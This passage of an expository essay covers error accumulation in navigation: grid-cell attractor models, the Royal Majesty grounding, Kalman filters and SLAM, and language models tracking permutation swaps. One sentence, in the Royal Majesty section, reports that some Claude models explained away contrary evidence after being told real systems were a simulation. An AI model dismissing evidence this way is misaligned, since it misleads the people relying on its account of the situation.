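dΔ/dt = v + φ + F(Δ) + noise

where v is the animal's true velocity and φ is a built-in asymmetry in the connections. The asymmetry carries the bump along at a constant rate even if the animal is standing still, so after a time t it has produced an error of φt. Random firing pushes the bump back and forth, and the variance of the resulting error is Dt, where D measures the strength of the noise. These are the same growth laws as for the bias and the accumulating noise of people walking. Because the bump can rest anywhere, nothing in the network pushes it back after such an error.

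The remaining term, F, represents uneven connections, which act like dips in the table. If the dips are regular and have strength κ, the bump's average speed is

√(v² − κ²)

A network of this kind can track fast movement fairly well but completely fail to register slow movement. With κ at 0.6, an animal running at speed 1 would register a speed of only 0.8. An animal running at 0.6 or less would eventually register no movement, because the bump would be stuck in a dip.

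### How long the estimate could last

*Accurate path integration in continuous attractor network models of grid cells* (Burak and Fiete, 2009) simulated a two-dimensional sheet of 128 by 128 neurons. Activity on the sheet forms a lattice of bumps instead of one, and as the lattice slides across the sheet, each neuron fires in the regular pattern of a grid cell. The simulation used the recorded movements of a rat that ran about 260 metres in 20 minutes. With no noise in the neurons, the accumulated error was less than 15 centimetres, while neighbouring grid points were 48 centimetres apart.

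Noise made the lattice drift even when there was no movement to track. The average squared drift grew in proportion to time, at a rate

D ∝ CV² / N

where N is the number of neurons and CV measures how irregularly they fire. Doubling the number of neurons therefore doubles the time before the drift reaches a given size. With about 10,000 neurons and a CV of 1, the lattice typically drifted by half the grid spacing in about 400 seconds. A cell would then be firing midway between its correct places. If the edges of the sheet were not joined to each other, the lattice could also rotate, and at the same noise level this ruined the pattern in about 85 seconds.

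In Burak and Fiete's simulations, the network could keep an accurate position for at most about 10 to 100 metres and 1 to 10 minutes across the settings they considered plausible. They found no clear record of how far rats can go by dead reckoning alone, and the studies they cite had tested foraging paths of only one to three metres.

The noise in this model arises in the stored position, whereas Stangl and colleagues traced most of the noise in people to the signals that feed the store. Both findings can be right, because drift of half the grid spacing (24 centimetres) in 400 seconds amounts to only about 9 centimetres in a minute, which would be hard to detect when a person estimates a distance of several metres.

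### Walls as external fixes

Real grid patterns stay stable for hours and even days, much longer than the simulated ones, so animals probably use landmarks to correct them. In *Environmental Boundaries as an Error Correction Mechanism for Grid Cells*, Hardcastle, Ganguli and Giocomo (2015) looked for this correction in recordings of 91 grid cells from 11 mice roaming a square arena with one-metre sides. They picked out more than 10,000 trips from the edge of the arena into the open and back, and measured how far each cell fired from the centre of the nearest patch where it normally fired.

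On trips longer than a minute, this distance averaged 1.12 patch radii in the first 20 seconds after the mouse left the edge and 1.29 in the last 20 seconds before it returned. The error grew by about 0.01 centimetres per second. Hardcastle and colleagues estimate that, if nothing corrected it, error growing at that rate would destroy the grid pattern within tens of minutes. They found no significant growth on trips of 20 to 60 seconds. The error depended on the time and distance since the mouse last encountered a wall, and it grew in both familiar and fairly new arenas.

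A cell might fire further from the centre of a patch because the patch has become blurred or because it has moved. Hardcastle and colleagues distinguished the two by looking at mice crossing a patch. If the patch has moved to one side, the cell will often fire as the mouse enters but not as it leaves, or the reverse. Blurring would not produce this pattern. The cells behaved as if their patches had moved, and more so later in a trip, though the latest period included only 62 crossings. Patches that a mouse crossed in succession also tended to have moved in the same direction. This fits the attractor model, in which the whole lattice drifts together.

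Visiting a wall corrected only part of the error. After a mouse visited the north or south wall, its grid cells were more accurate along the north–south axis than after a visit to the east or west wall, and the opposite held for the east–west axis. An animal can tell from a long straight wall how far away the wall is, but not where it is along the wall. The error also fell after visits in which the mouse came no closer than 7 centimetres to the wall, so touch was not necessary. Pausing in the open did not reset the error.

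In the model of Poll and colleagues, strengthening the correction from landmarks always reduces the error if landmarks are constantly available, but there is an optimal strength if they appear only occasionally. This is because the correction continues for some time after the animal has passed a landmark, and one that is too strong keeps moving the bump after the landmark information is out of date.

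### Measurement and inference

Hardcastle and colleagues measured where grid cells fired and inferred that border cells, neurons in the same region that fire near walls, may correct the grid cells' errors. They built a network in which each border cell activates the grid cells that should be active at its wall, and the simulation reproduced their results. They did not switch off border cells in a living mouse to see whether the correction stopped. *Dynamic self-organized error-correction of grid cells by border cells* (2018) shows in another model that border cells can learn the right connections as the animal explores. Place cells, which fire at particular locations, could also provide the correction. In *Place cells dynamically refine grid cell activities to reduce error accumulation*, Fernandez-Leon, Uysal and Ji (2022) got a similar reduction in error from simulated place cells.

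The attractor network is also an inference, though a well-supported one. *Microcircuits for spatial coding in the medial entorhinal cortex* (Tukker, Beed and colleagues, 2021) reviews evidence that related grid cells keep their firing patterns aligned with one another in darkness and during sleep. This suggests that connections between the cells hold the pattern together, as the model requires. But other models can produce grid-like firing without such a network, and the pattern could in theory come from neighbouring regions that send signals to the grid cells.

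The best evidence that animals act on signals from drifting cells concerns direction. The mouse homing study describes an experiment in which Valerio and Taube recorded from head-direction cells, which fire when the head points a particular way. In rats returning home with food, drift in these cells' preferred directions predicted the error in the rat's path. The homing study found something similar in the mouse hippocampus. About a quarter of the firing fields there kept a fixed position relative to the lever, wherever the lever was, and in 24% of the cells with such fields, activity predicted the direction the mouse would take home.

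Resetting at walls also depends on the walls staying where they are. *Environmental deformations dynamically shift the grid cell spatial metric* considers what should happen when an experimenter changes the shape of a familiar arena. Border cells would still reset the grid to the position it had for each wall before the change. The grid should therefore shift whenever the animal goes from one wall to another, and a map averaged over the whole session would look distorted. The usual correction would introduce an error at any wall that had moved.

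## The Royal Majesty, a ship that did not know its position

Navigators at sea correct their dead reckoning with fixes from satellites, radio stations, buoys and the depth of the water. The cruise ship Royal Majesty had equipment for all of these when it left Bermuda for Boston on 9 June 1995 with 1,509 people on board. About 34 hours later it ran aground near Nantucket Island, 17 nautical miles (about 31 kilometres) from where its officers thought it was. Nobody was hurt, but repairs and lost business cost about $7 million.

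The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the voyage from logs and testimony in *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997). The ship's GPS antenna cable ran unprotected across the bridge roof. At 12:52, about 50 minutes after departure, the cable separated from its connector far enough to cut off the satellite signal. The signal returned briefly at 13:09 but was permanently lost by 13:12. The NTSB could not determine what had loosened the cable.

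Raytheon had designed the GPS receiver in the 1980s, before the satellite network was complete, to switch to dead reckoning when it had no satellite signal. It then calculated the ship's position from the gyrocompass heading and the speed log, without accounting for sideways drift from wind and current. The NTSB estimated that the east-northeast wind, at about 16 knots, could create a current strong enough to carry the ship about 8 miles west-southwest in a day. The wind also pushed on the ship's tall sides. The autopilot kept the calculated position on the planned route while the ship drifted west of it.

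The push kept roughly the same direction, so it acted as a bias. The error grew by about half a mile per hour on average, reaching 17 miles in 33 hours. The ship covered some 600 miles in that time, so the error was a little under 3% of the distance travelled. The NTSB says the crew missed the problem for "more than 34 hours", which matches the log only if the count starts at departure. The log shows about 33 and a half hours between the first loss of signal and the grounding at 22:25 on 10 June.

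### Two calculations that agreed

The receiver marked its positions as invalid by changing a status flag in the data it sent to the autopilot. But it still labelled the data as GPS, and STN Atlas, which made the autopilot, had not programmed the autopilot to read the flag. STN Atlas's designers expected a receiver that lost its satellite signal to send blank positions or repeat the last one, and a repeated position would have set off an alarm. If the receiver had had no fallback, the crew would probably have learned of the fault within minutes.

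The autopilot checked the receiver's position against its own dead reckoning and sounded an alarm if the two differed by more than 200 metres. Without satellite signals, the receiver calculated its position from the same compass and speed log as the autopilot, so both positions were wrong by the same amount and the alarm stayed silent. Whenever the two positions agreed, the autopilot also restarted its own calculation from the receiver's position, which would have erased any slow divergence before it reached 200 metres.

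The officers relied on this alarm. The receiver showed SOL and DR, for "solution" and "dead reckoning", in small characters on a screen in the chart room, and it chirped for one second when it lost the satellites. The officers had seen these letters during short signal faults that usually set off the autopilot's louder alarm as well. The receiver also had a switch for an external alarm, but the installer had never connected one.

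The master required his officers to plot the ship's position on a chart every hour. They took the coordinates from the GPS receiver, so the chart always matched the screen. They made the same mistake as the shop clerk who looked for a rug on the computer instead of on the racks.

### Fixes that nobody used

Several sources of information did not depend on the receiver.

| Available fix | What it could have shown | What happened |
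|---|---|---|
| Loran-C, a radio system with stations on land | The true position; near the US coast it normally agreed with GPS to within about 500 metres | The second officer did not check it; the navigator and chief officer said that they did |
| Depth sounder | Water far too shallow for the planned route, perhaps 40 minutes before the grounding | The alarm stood at 0 metres, its harbour setting, instead of 3 |
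| First buoy of the Boston shipping lanes, due about 19:20 | That the ship was not in the lanes | The chief officer mistook another buoy for it |
| Second buoy of the lanes | The same | The second officer did not see it, but told the master that he had |
| Red lights on Nantucket's radio towers, after 20:30 | That the island was much too close | Lookouts reported them; the second officer took no action |
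| Radar at its 12-mile range | Nantucket itself | The second officer had reduced the range to 6 miles |
| Blue and white water ahead, after 22:10 | Shoals | A lookout reported it; the second officer took no action |

The testimony about Loran-C is hard to believe. The chief officer said that at 17:00 and 18:00 Loran-C showed the ship about a mile southeast of the GPS position. If the ship drifted at a steady rate, the gap by then would have been about 14 miles, to the west. Loran-C showed the correct position after the grounding, with no sign of an earlier fault. The NTSB concluded that the officers were not deliberately comparing the two systems.

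The first buoy seemed to give independent support for the mistaken position, which did more harm than finding no buoy would have done. At 18:45 the chief officer saw a radar target at about the time, distance and bearing he expected. It passed 1.5 miles to port at 19:20, but glare from the setting sun kept him from identifying it by eye. The target was probably a different buoy, which marked a wreck 15 miles west-southwest of the one he was looking for. The ship was off course by about the same distance in about the same direction, so this buoy appeared where he expected the other one. The chief officer told the master that the ship had passed the buoy and did not mention that he had not seen it.

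When the second buoy did not appear, the second officer decided that perhaps the radar had missed it. He told the master that he had seen it. He later testified that he said this because he had "checked the GPS and was on track". Some Claude models explained away contrary evidence in a similar way after being told that real systems were a simulation.

At about 22:20 the ship veered suddenly. The master ran to the bridge, switched on the second radar at its 12-mile range and saw Nantucket less than 10 miles away. He ordered a hard turn to the right, but the ship ran aground before the helmsman could respond. The ship drew 19 feet 6 inches, and the water was about 11 feet deep, according to the NTSB's *Safety Recommendation M-95-28* (1995).

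The NTSB blamed the officers' overreliance on automation, the second officer's inaction, poor training by the cruise line and the design of the bridge system. It recommended that such systems compare several independent position receivers and warn the crew when they disagree. *On Your Watch*, a human-factors analysis of the accident, argues that automation appears to have created new ways for navigation to fail. The accident supports that view, because the system's fallback hid the fault by continuing to supply positions.

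### The Kalman filter

The standard method of combining dead reckoning with fixes is the Kalman filter. It is a compact form of belief state. If uncertainty follows a bell curve, two numbers describe it: a best estimate x and a variance P, whose square root is the typical error. For a traveller moving along a line, each step changes them as follows:

x ← x + believed movement

P ← P + Q

Q is the variance that one step of dead reckoning adds. When a fix z arrives, with variance R, the filter calculates a weight K and moves the estimate part of the way towards the fix:

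K = P / (P + R)

x ← x + K(z − x)

P ← (1 − K)P

K is close to 1 when the estimate is much less certain than the fix, and close to 0 when the estimate is much more certain.

Suppose Q is 0.01 and R is 0.04, so a step adds a typical error of 0.1 step lengths and a fix has a typical error of 0.2 step lengths. With a fix every 25 steps, P grows by 0.25 between fixes and soon settles into a cycle. Just before each fix, P is 0.285, which gives K = 0.285/0.325 = 0.88, and just after the fix, P is 0.035. The typical error swings between 0.19 and 0.53 step lengths, no matter how long the journey is. Without any fixes, P reaches 10 after 1,000 steps, and the typical error is 3.2 step lengths.

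More frequent fixes help more here than more accurate ones. Perfect fixes every 25 steps would lower the peak error only from 0.53 to 0.50, while the original imperfect fixes would lower it to 0.28 if they came every five steps. Even after 1,000 steps without a fix, a single one cuts the typical error in the estimate from 3.2 to 0.2. But it cannot undo what the traveller has already done, as the master of the Royal Majesty found when he saw Nantucket on the radar.

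The formula for P assumes that dead-reckoning errors average zero. A steady current violates this assumption by adding a bias, so the true error eventually outgrows √P. Engineers often deal with this by having the filter estimate the current as well. But that requires position fixes, so the Royal Majesty's equipment could not have estimated the current's strength from compass and speed readings alone.

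### A filter that is too sure of itself

The filter calculates P from assumptions, so P matches the real uncertainty only if those assumptions are right. Suppose an engineer sets Q to 0.0001, which is a hundred times too small. After 1,000 steps without a fix, P is 0.1, which gives a typical error of 0.32, while the true typical error is still 3.2.

This is dangerous because many systems discard fixes that look like faulty readings. A common rule rejects any fix more than three standard deviations from the estimate, where the standard deviation of the difference is √(P + R). The rule would reject about 0.3% of good fixes with the correct P, but about 72% with P at 0.1, because the limit is then only 1.1 step lengths. One rejection also makes the next more likely, since the error that caused it is still there.

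Something similar may have happened on the evening the Royal Majesty ran aground. At 20:42 and 20:45 two fishing boats radioed the cruise ship, and one of them gave the position where it had seen the ship. The NTSB could not determine whether the second officer heard the calls, but thought it reasonable that he did not answer, partly because the position was about 17 miles from where he believed the ship was. The size of the error therefore made the call seem less likely to concern his ship. The call also conveyed no urgency. The fishermen said more plainly that the ship was not going the right way, but only to each other and in Portuguese.

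Filters can become overconfident even when engineers choose Q and R correctly. Researchers discovered this in robots that map unfamiliar surroundings while working out their own position on the map, a task called simultaneous localization and mapping, or SLAM. Early systems used the extended Kalman filter, which approximates the curved geometry of turning and sighting with straight lines around the current estimate. According to *Affine EKF* (2024), Julier and Uhlmann showed in 2001 that this filter always understates its uncertainty in a basic version of the task, even if the robot is standing still. In 2006, Bailey and colleagues confirmed in simulations that the filter eventually becomes overconfident, though the problem takes a long time to become apparent. They also found that better approximations of the usual kind could not fundamentally prevent it.

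Later work traced the fault to the robot's heading. A robot that sees landmarks only in relation to itself cannot determine which way is north, because turning the robot and the whole map together would leave every sighting unchanged. *An EKF-SLAM algorithm with consistency properties* (2015) explains that the filter's variance for the heading shrinks anyway. The filter makes each approximation around a slightly different estimate and treats the small mismatches between them as information.

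That paper fixed the fault by redefining the error that the filter approximates. *Exploiting Symmetries to Design EKFs with Consistency Properties for Navigation and SLAM* (2019) reports simulations and real experiments in which this kind of filter outperformed the ordinary one. It concludes that extended Kalman filters are not inherently overconfident.

Another method, the particle filter, represents the belief state as a set of guesses, and can fail when repeated selection of the best guesses leaves only one. Sansoni and Tosetti (2026) argue in *The SLAM Confidence Trap* that the field has since neglected the whole problem. The two benchmarks that have dominated the field since 2012 measure how close a robot's path is to the true one, but do not test whether its stated uncertainty is right. A system can therefore do well on them and still be unable to detect reliably when it is lost.

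### Recognising a place

A basic Kalman filter corrects a robot's estimate of its present position but not its past positions. A robot that is building a map needs both, because it places each wall according to where it estimated it was when it detected the wall. *Semantic Visual Simultaneous Localization and Mapping* (2025) describes loop closure, in which the robot recognises a place it has visited before, calculates how far its estimate has drifted, and corrects its entire path and map.

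Many systems do this with a pose graph, a network that links each past position to the next by the movement the robot measured between them. Recognising a place adds a link between two distant points in the journey. The software then looks for the set of positions that best fits all the links, giving more weight to the reliable ones. For positions along a line, it minimises

Σ cᵢ²/Q + g²/R

where cᵢ is the correction to step i and g is the part of the gap that remains open.

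Suppose a robot returns to a door after 100 steps, but its estimated position is 2 step lengths from the door. With the same Q and R as before, the best solution changes every step by 2 × 0.01/(100 × 0.01 + 0.04), or 0.019 step lengths. Together, these changes close 1.92 step lengths of the gap and move the halfway point by 0.96.

But buildings contain many identical doors. If the robot is really at a different door, 20 step lengths away, the same calculation distorts a nearly correct path by 19 step lengths. If the robot had instead failed to recognise the right door, it would have been left with its dead-reckoning error, which is typically 1 step length after 100 steps. For this reason, Olivastri, Pretto and Fischer (2026), in *TACO*, consider false matches more dangerous than missed ones. A single false match can invalidate a whole path. *Geometric Multi-Session Map Merging with Learned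 Local Descriptors* (2025) gives the same warning about combining maps from separate trips.

A robot can test a match against its estimated position before accepting it. After 100 steps, a jump of 20 step lengths is about 20 times the typical error, so the test would reject it. After 10,000 steps without a correction, the typical error is 10 step lengths, so the same false match is only two standard deviations away and would pass. Olivastri and colleagues note this weakness in their own first test, where long stretches of dead reckoning can absorb the error of a false match. Well-founded uncertainty therefore makes a system more likely to accept a false match, though overconfidence would make it reject good fixes. A match that agrees with a wrong estimate, as the Royal Majesty's buoy did, will pass at any level of confidence.

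Robots can also check matches against one another. *Who Went Where When on the Lunar Surface* (2026) describes two main approaches. One searches for the largest set of matches in which every pair agrees. The other starts from a simplified version of the problem and gradually reduces the influence of matches that do not fit.

Olivastri and colleagues added false matches to four recorded robot journeys and tested several methods on them, counting a run as a success if the final path was accurate to within 0.75 metres. When false matches were as numerous as true ones, the methods succeeded in between 0% and 95% of runs. Their first test alone, which never reconsiders a match it has accepted, succeeded in 67.5%. Adding a second check that periodically re-examined the latest accepted matches raised this to 90%. The false matches linked random points on the path, so they would rarely have agreed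 with one another. Real buildings may be harder, because two corridors that look alike can produce many false matches that all agree.

*LoCal-RIO* (2026) treats new matches more cautiously. It limits the influence of each one at first, then adjusts the limit once later matches provide evidence for or against that match.

None of this is enough if someone deliberately supplies false information. *Who Went Where When on the Lunar Surface* finds the two main approaches insufficient against a rover that actively misleads the others. Sansoni and Tosetti describe attacks on aircraft in which counterfeit satellite signals can throw the inertial navigation system far off course because it keeps using them to correct itself.

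### Drift without satellites

Drift in modern vehicles depends heavily on their sensors. *Odyssey* (2025) measured the drift of a high-grade inertial system in a car as it drove through car parks without satellite reception. The system drifted about 30 centimetres over an average of 450 metres, or 0.067% of the distance. Several leading methods that use lidar, a laser scanner that measures distances, typically drift about ten times as much. In *P-POSEMEM* (2026), a wheeled robot drove a 99-metre loop indoors. Its lidar position estimate ended about 10 centimetres from the start, or 0.10% of the distance driven, while the estimate from its stereo camera and motion sensors ended about 20 metres away, or 20%.

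It is not safe to apply such percentages to longer journeys. The usual benchmark method, which *FoMo* (2026) applies to a robot in a Canadian forest, averages the drift over stretches of 100 to 800 metres. But without a compass, a vehicle's heading errors make its position error grow faster than the distance travelled, as they do for people walking without landmarks.

*Odometer-Agnostic Drift Correction Using OpenStreetMap Lane Geometry* (2026) tested longer drives from KITTI-360, a collection of recordings from a car. One lidar method had an average position error of 83 metres and another 334. Matching the shape of each estimated path to the lanes on a public street map reduced these errors to 12 and 19 metres. The matching worked less well on a motorway, where parallel lanes look alike and long straight stretches make it hard to tell how far along the road the car is.

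On one shorter drive, the correction raised the error from 0.38 to 1.10 metres. The map may have been less accurate there than the estimate. The method fully applies each correction it accepts, whereas a Kalman filter with realistic values of P and R would have given such a fix little weight.

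## Language models following a long series of swaps

Language models often have to track facts such as which folder a file is in. The answer is either right or wrong, whereas an estimate of distance can be slightly wrong, and small random errors in it partly cancel. Researchers use a simple puzzle to study how models track this kind of fact. Five people start in five rooms. Each line of a long list gives two people who swap rooms, and the task is to work out where everyone ends up.

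Each line is easy to read, but combining them is hard because the room a person moves into depends on all the earlier swaps. The table shows four swaps tracked twice, once correctly and once with the second line misread as "Bob and David swap".

| Line | Correct account, rooms 1 to 5 | Account with line 2 misread |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Alice, Bob, Carol, David, Emma | Alice, Bob, Carol, David, Emma |
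| 1. Alice and Bob swap | Bob, Alice, Carol, David, Emma | Bob, Alice, Carol, David, Emma |
| 2. Bob and Carol swap | Carol, Alice, Bob, David, Emma | David, Alice, Carol, Bob, Emma |
| 3. Carol and David swap | David, Alice, Bob, Carol, Emma | Carol, Alice, David, Bob, Emma |
| 4. Alice and Emma swap | David, Emma, Bob, Carol, Alice | Carol, Emma, David, Bob, Alice |

The reader applies the last two swaps correctly but still ends with the wrong people in rooms 1, 3 and 4, and those rooms will stay wrong however many correct swaps follow. Let T be the true arrangement and E the shuffle of rooms that turns it into the mistaken one, ET. A further swap g changes T to Tg and ET to ETg, so E stays the same. The error can still move from one person to another. If Bob and Emma swap next, the reader will have Bob in the right room and Emma in the wrong one.

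A misread swap therefore causes a lasting error, like the wrong opening count in the warehouse, which left the record wrong by the same amount a year later. A second misreading changes the error but will rarely undo it exactly. If a reader misreads each line independently with probability p, the chance of reading n lines without a mistake is (1 − p)ⁿ. At a rate of one misreading per 1,000 lines, that chance is 37% for a list of 1,000 lines. For a 99% chance on the same list, the rate can be no higher than about one per 100,000.

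### The permutation group S5

The 120 ways to rearrange five things form the permutation group S5, in which two rearrangements are combined by doing one after the other. A swap is one of the 120, and a series of swaps can produce any of the others. The word problem for S5 is to find the single rearrangement, g₁g₂…gₙ, that has the same effect as a sequence of rearrangements g₁, g₂, …, gₙ. Working out who is in which room after a list of swaps is a case of this problem. Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024) show in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* that following a chess game is at least as hard as the word problem for S5 if the notation gives only the starting and target squares of each move.

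The order of the swaps matters, even with three people, so a model can't find the final arrangement just by counting how often each pair swapped. With three or four people, the problem still breaks down into simple counting. Five is the smallest number for which it does not, which is what mathematicians mean when they call S5 non-solvable.

### What the theory rules out

Most language models are transformers, which pass each token (a word or piece of a word) up through a fixed stack of layers. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu, 2026) explains why this makes state hard to track. Information never flows down the stack within a single pass, so if a model works out the arrangement after one swap in one layer, it can only work out the next arrangement in a higher layer. A model that handled swaps one at a time would soon run out of layers.

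The model can work faster by combining neighbouring swaps into pairs, then pairs into fours, and so on, which takes about ten rounds for 1,000 swaps and 20 for a million. It still needs more layers as the list gets longer.

Two classes of problems from complexity theory, TC0 and NC1, make the limit precise. TC0 contains the problems that can be solved by circuits whose depth stays fixed as the input gets longer and whose number of gates grows no faster than a power of the input length. Besides ordinary logic gates, these circuits may use threshold gates, which output 1 if at least k of their inputs are 1. NC1 contains the problems that can be solved by circuits whose gates take only two inputs but whose depth may grow with the logarithm of the input length. Every problem in TC0 is also in NC1.

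Merrill and Sabharwal proved in 2023 that a transformer with a fixed number of layers, and numerical precision that grows only logarithmically with input length, can solve only problems in TC0 in a single pass. TC0 is the class of problems solvable by polynomial-size threshold circuits of fixed depth. Barrington had shown in the 1980s that the word problem for S5 is complete for NC1, meaning that it belongs to NC1 and every other NC1 problem can be translated into it by a simple procedure. If the S5 problem were in TC0, the two classes would be the same. So if they differ, no transformer of this kind can solve the swap puzzle at every length. Merrill and colleagues extended the result to S4 and Mamba, two state-space models that look better suited to the puzzle because they carry a running state from token to token.

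The conjecture that TC0 and NC1 differ appears to have still been unproved in late November 2026. In September, *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) called it the only unproved assumption behind its results. On 18 November, Lee (2026) also treated it as a conjecture in *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models*. A week later, Aaronson (2026) listed long-standing questions in complexity theory that AI systems had just settled in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, and this was not among them. Aaronson expects many more such results, so the conjecture may not stay open for long.

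If the conjecture is true, the theorem rules out any single model that works at all lengths. It implies little about any particular list, because a large enough network of fixed depth could solve the puzzle for any fixed length, if only by storing every answer. *Ceiling of a Task* derives a stronger result from the conjecture, that at infinitely many lengths fixed-depth circuits fail on typical sequences as well as on specially chosen ones. But this result does not identify those lengths or show that 1,000 swaps is too many.

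Models also fail on sequences far too short for the theorem to matter. Lee gave two models sequences of arbitrary S5 rearrangements and did not let them write out any reasoning. Qwen3.5-0.8B-Base answered 296 of 299 questions correctly after one rearrangement, but only 2 of 299 after two. The much larger Qwen3.8-27B answered 3 of 100 correctly after two rearrangements, and usually repeated the latest one as if nothing had come before it. Two rearrangements are well within what a transformer can combine in principle, so these failures must have come from what the models had learned.

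### How trained networks combine swaps

Transformers can do better when trained on the task. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, trained models from the small GPT-2 and Pythia families to predict the arrangement after each step in sequences of 100 rearrangements. They then looked inside the networks to see how the models tracked the arrangement.

In one test, researchers altered the first rearrangement in a sequence and ran the model on the altered version. They then copied in activations from the original run, at one layer and for all positions up to a chosen point, and checked whether the original answer came back. In another, they trained a simple classifier to read the arrangement from the activations at each layer. The number of positions the classifier could read grew roughly exponentially with depth, as expected if each layer joined neighbouring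 stretches of the sequence and doubled their length. At that rate, seven layers would cover all 100 rearrangements. A network that worked through the sequence one rearrangement at a time would settle only about one more position per layer.

Some networks seemed to use only the joining method. Others first worked out whether the whole sequence amounted to an even or odd number of swaps, which requires only counting and rules out half of the 120 arrangements. They then joined stretches to narrow down the rest. Which method a network learned depended on its architecture, its earlier training and the order of the training data. Networks that used only the joining method tended to perform better on long sequences.

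Both kinds of network were accurate up to a certain length, close to that of the training sequences, and then got much worse. In dead reckoning, by contrast, the error builds up along the way. The networks don't seem to have kept a running record of the arrangement and updated it with each rearrangement. Their middle layers mostly held the combined effects of stretches of the sequence. Li and colleagues leave open whether large models use the same methods to follow events described in ordinary language.

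### Writing out the steps

A model can get around the limit on depth by writing down intermediate results, a practice called chain of thought. Each token it writes is fed back in as input, so an arrangement that took many layers to work out is available to the first layer when the model handles the next swap. Merrill and Sabharwal showed in 2024 that a transformer can in principle solve the S5 problem at any length if the number of written steps grows in proportion to the length of the input.

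When Qwen3.8-27B wrote out its steps, its correct answers for two rearrangements rose from three to 96 out of 100, and Lee found no errors at 8, 16 or 32 rearrangements. The model wrote about 230 to 250 tokens per rearrangement at these lengths. It got every intermediate arrangement right in 23 of 25 sequences of 64 rearrangements, six of eight sequences of 128, and one of four sequences of 256. If its errors were independent, those figures would imply an error rate of about 0.1% per step at 64 and 0.5% at 256. The samples are tiny, but they suggest the model may have become less reliable at each step as its working grew longer.

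Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026) offer a reason in *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)*. The 2024 result shows that a suitable transformer exists, but not that training on short examples will produce it. Kraus and colleagues analysed an idealised model of learning. They found that, with a fixed vocabulary, the problems a transformer can learn from short examples and then solve at any length all lie in TC0, even if it writes out its steps. The limit comes from two operations that a long chain of thought needs: copying text exactly and finding the latest of many entries about the same thing.

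They propose changing the format of the model's working. If each item has its own unique label, the model can find its place by matching labels. If each entry records the old value as well as the new one, the model can recover the current value by counting changes, without finding the latest entry. Both changes improved performance on longer problems in their experiments.

Rahmani (2026), in *Debugging Code World Models*, found that the main problem in practice was copying the program's commands correctly. The study tested a transformer trained to simulate programs by writing out each command and then the value of every variable. The programs rearranged five variables between 8 and 128 times. Accuracy collapsed beyond 64 steps, mainly because the model miscopied a command, which made every later value wrong. It usually updated the variables correctly for the command it had written. When Rahmani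 supplied the correct command at each step, the model got the final values right 90% of the time after 128 steps.

### Four levels of difficulty

Swapping is the hardest to track of several ways to change a variable. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (Petty, Merrill and Sabharwal, 2026) sorts tracking problems into four levels by the updates they allow.

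| Level | Example | What the tracker has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Constants | let x = 4 | Remember a value that never changes |
| Overwriting | x = 4, later x = 2 | Find the latest value |
| Self-reference | x = x + 5 | Combine all changes since the last overwrite |
| Swapping | x and y exchange values | Follow values from one variable to another |

The levels come from a theorem that Krohn and Rhodes published in 1965. It states that any system with finitely many states can be built from a few kinds of simple parts, somewhat as any whole number can be built by multiplying primes. Systems in the first three levels need only write-once switches, switches that can be reset, and counters that return to zero after a prime number of steps. The fourth level also allows parts such as the group of even rearrangements of five objects, which can't be built from switches and counters.

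An early mistake is much more likely to matter on the two higher levels, self-reference and swapping. Petty and colleagues measured the share of steps at which changing a variable's value could affect the final result. The median was 0.08 for constants and overwriting, 0.76 for self-reference and 0.75 for swapping. Overwriting corrects one variable from outside the tracker, since "Alice enters the canteen" gives her location regardless of what the tracker had recorded. The short Python programs they examined from another benchmark were often near one extreme or the other, so ordinary code contains both kinds of tracking.

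Their benchmark, StateBench, contains problems at each level with 8 to 64,000 assignments to between 2 and 16 variables. They wrote the hardest problems first, mixing swaps with up to 64 overwrites, then made easier versions by replacing the swaps with simpler updates in the same places. Each problem comes in six formats, including code, spreadsheet cells and people moving between rooms.

Networks with 275 million parameters were trained on problems of 8 to 256 assignments and tested on longer ones. The transformers learned constants and overwriting well at the training lengths, but their accuracy fell on longer problems, either as soon as the problems exceeded the training length or at about ten times that length. They did not fully learn swapping, even at the training lengths.

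Petty and colleagues also trained Gated DeltaNet, a recurrent network that stores information in a matrix and updates it at each token. The update multiplies the stored matrix by

I − βkkᵀ

where I is the identity matrix, k is a vector of length one and β is a number that the network chooses. With k = (1, −1)/√2 and β = 2, this is the matrix with rows (0, 1) and (1, 0), which swaps two stored rows. If β cannot exceed 1, a single update can shrink or erase stored information but cannot swap it. Both versions of the network handled the first three levels perfectly at up to 250 times the training length. On swapping, the version that allowed β up to 2 stayed accurate to about ten times the training length, while the other failed as soon as problems got longer than that. Hybrids of transformer and recurrent layers performed much like the recurrent networks.

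An architecture that can learn to follow swaps does not necessarily learn to do so from ordinary text. Olmo-3, a 7-billion-parameter transformer, and its hybrid version were both trained on general data. They did well with constants and reached about 90% on overwriting, but did no better than chance on swapping at any length.

Four commercial models, Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, performed well on the first two levels. All four fell to chance level on self-reference and swapping somewhere between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens of input.

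### A thousand swaps in five rooms

Lee got much better results from some commercial models on lists of room swaps. The documents were in Korean, five each with 100, 300 and 1,000 numbered lines. An answer counted as correct only if it put all five people in the right rooms. Ten models tried the longest documents by reasoning without tools. Lee also tested a method in which the model reads 50 lines at a time and lists the pairs who swapped. Ordinary software, called the external register, then combines these swaps using a table of all 120 × 120 products in S5.

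| Model | Correct by reasoning alone, of five | Correct with the register, of five |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5 | 5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 5 | – |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 5 | 5 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 4 | 5 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 4 | – |
| Grok 4.7 | 1 | – |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 0 | 5 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0 | 5 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0 | 5 |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra | 0 | 5 |

All seven models that Lee tested both ways at this length solved every document with the register. Using the register was also faster, partly because the model could read several chunks at once. Sonnet's median time fell from 136 seconds to 10, and the average cost fell by 55%.

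Five documents is a small sample, and in one of them everyone happened to end up where they had started, so a model could get that document right by answering that nobody had moved. Terra, Luna and Qwen placed fewer people correctly on average than they would have by giving that answer for every document. Nemotron reached its output limit of 32,768 tokens on every document without giving an answer.

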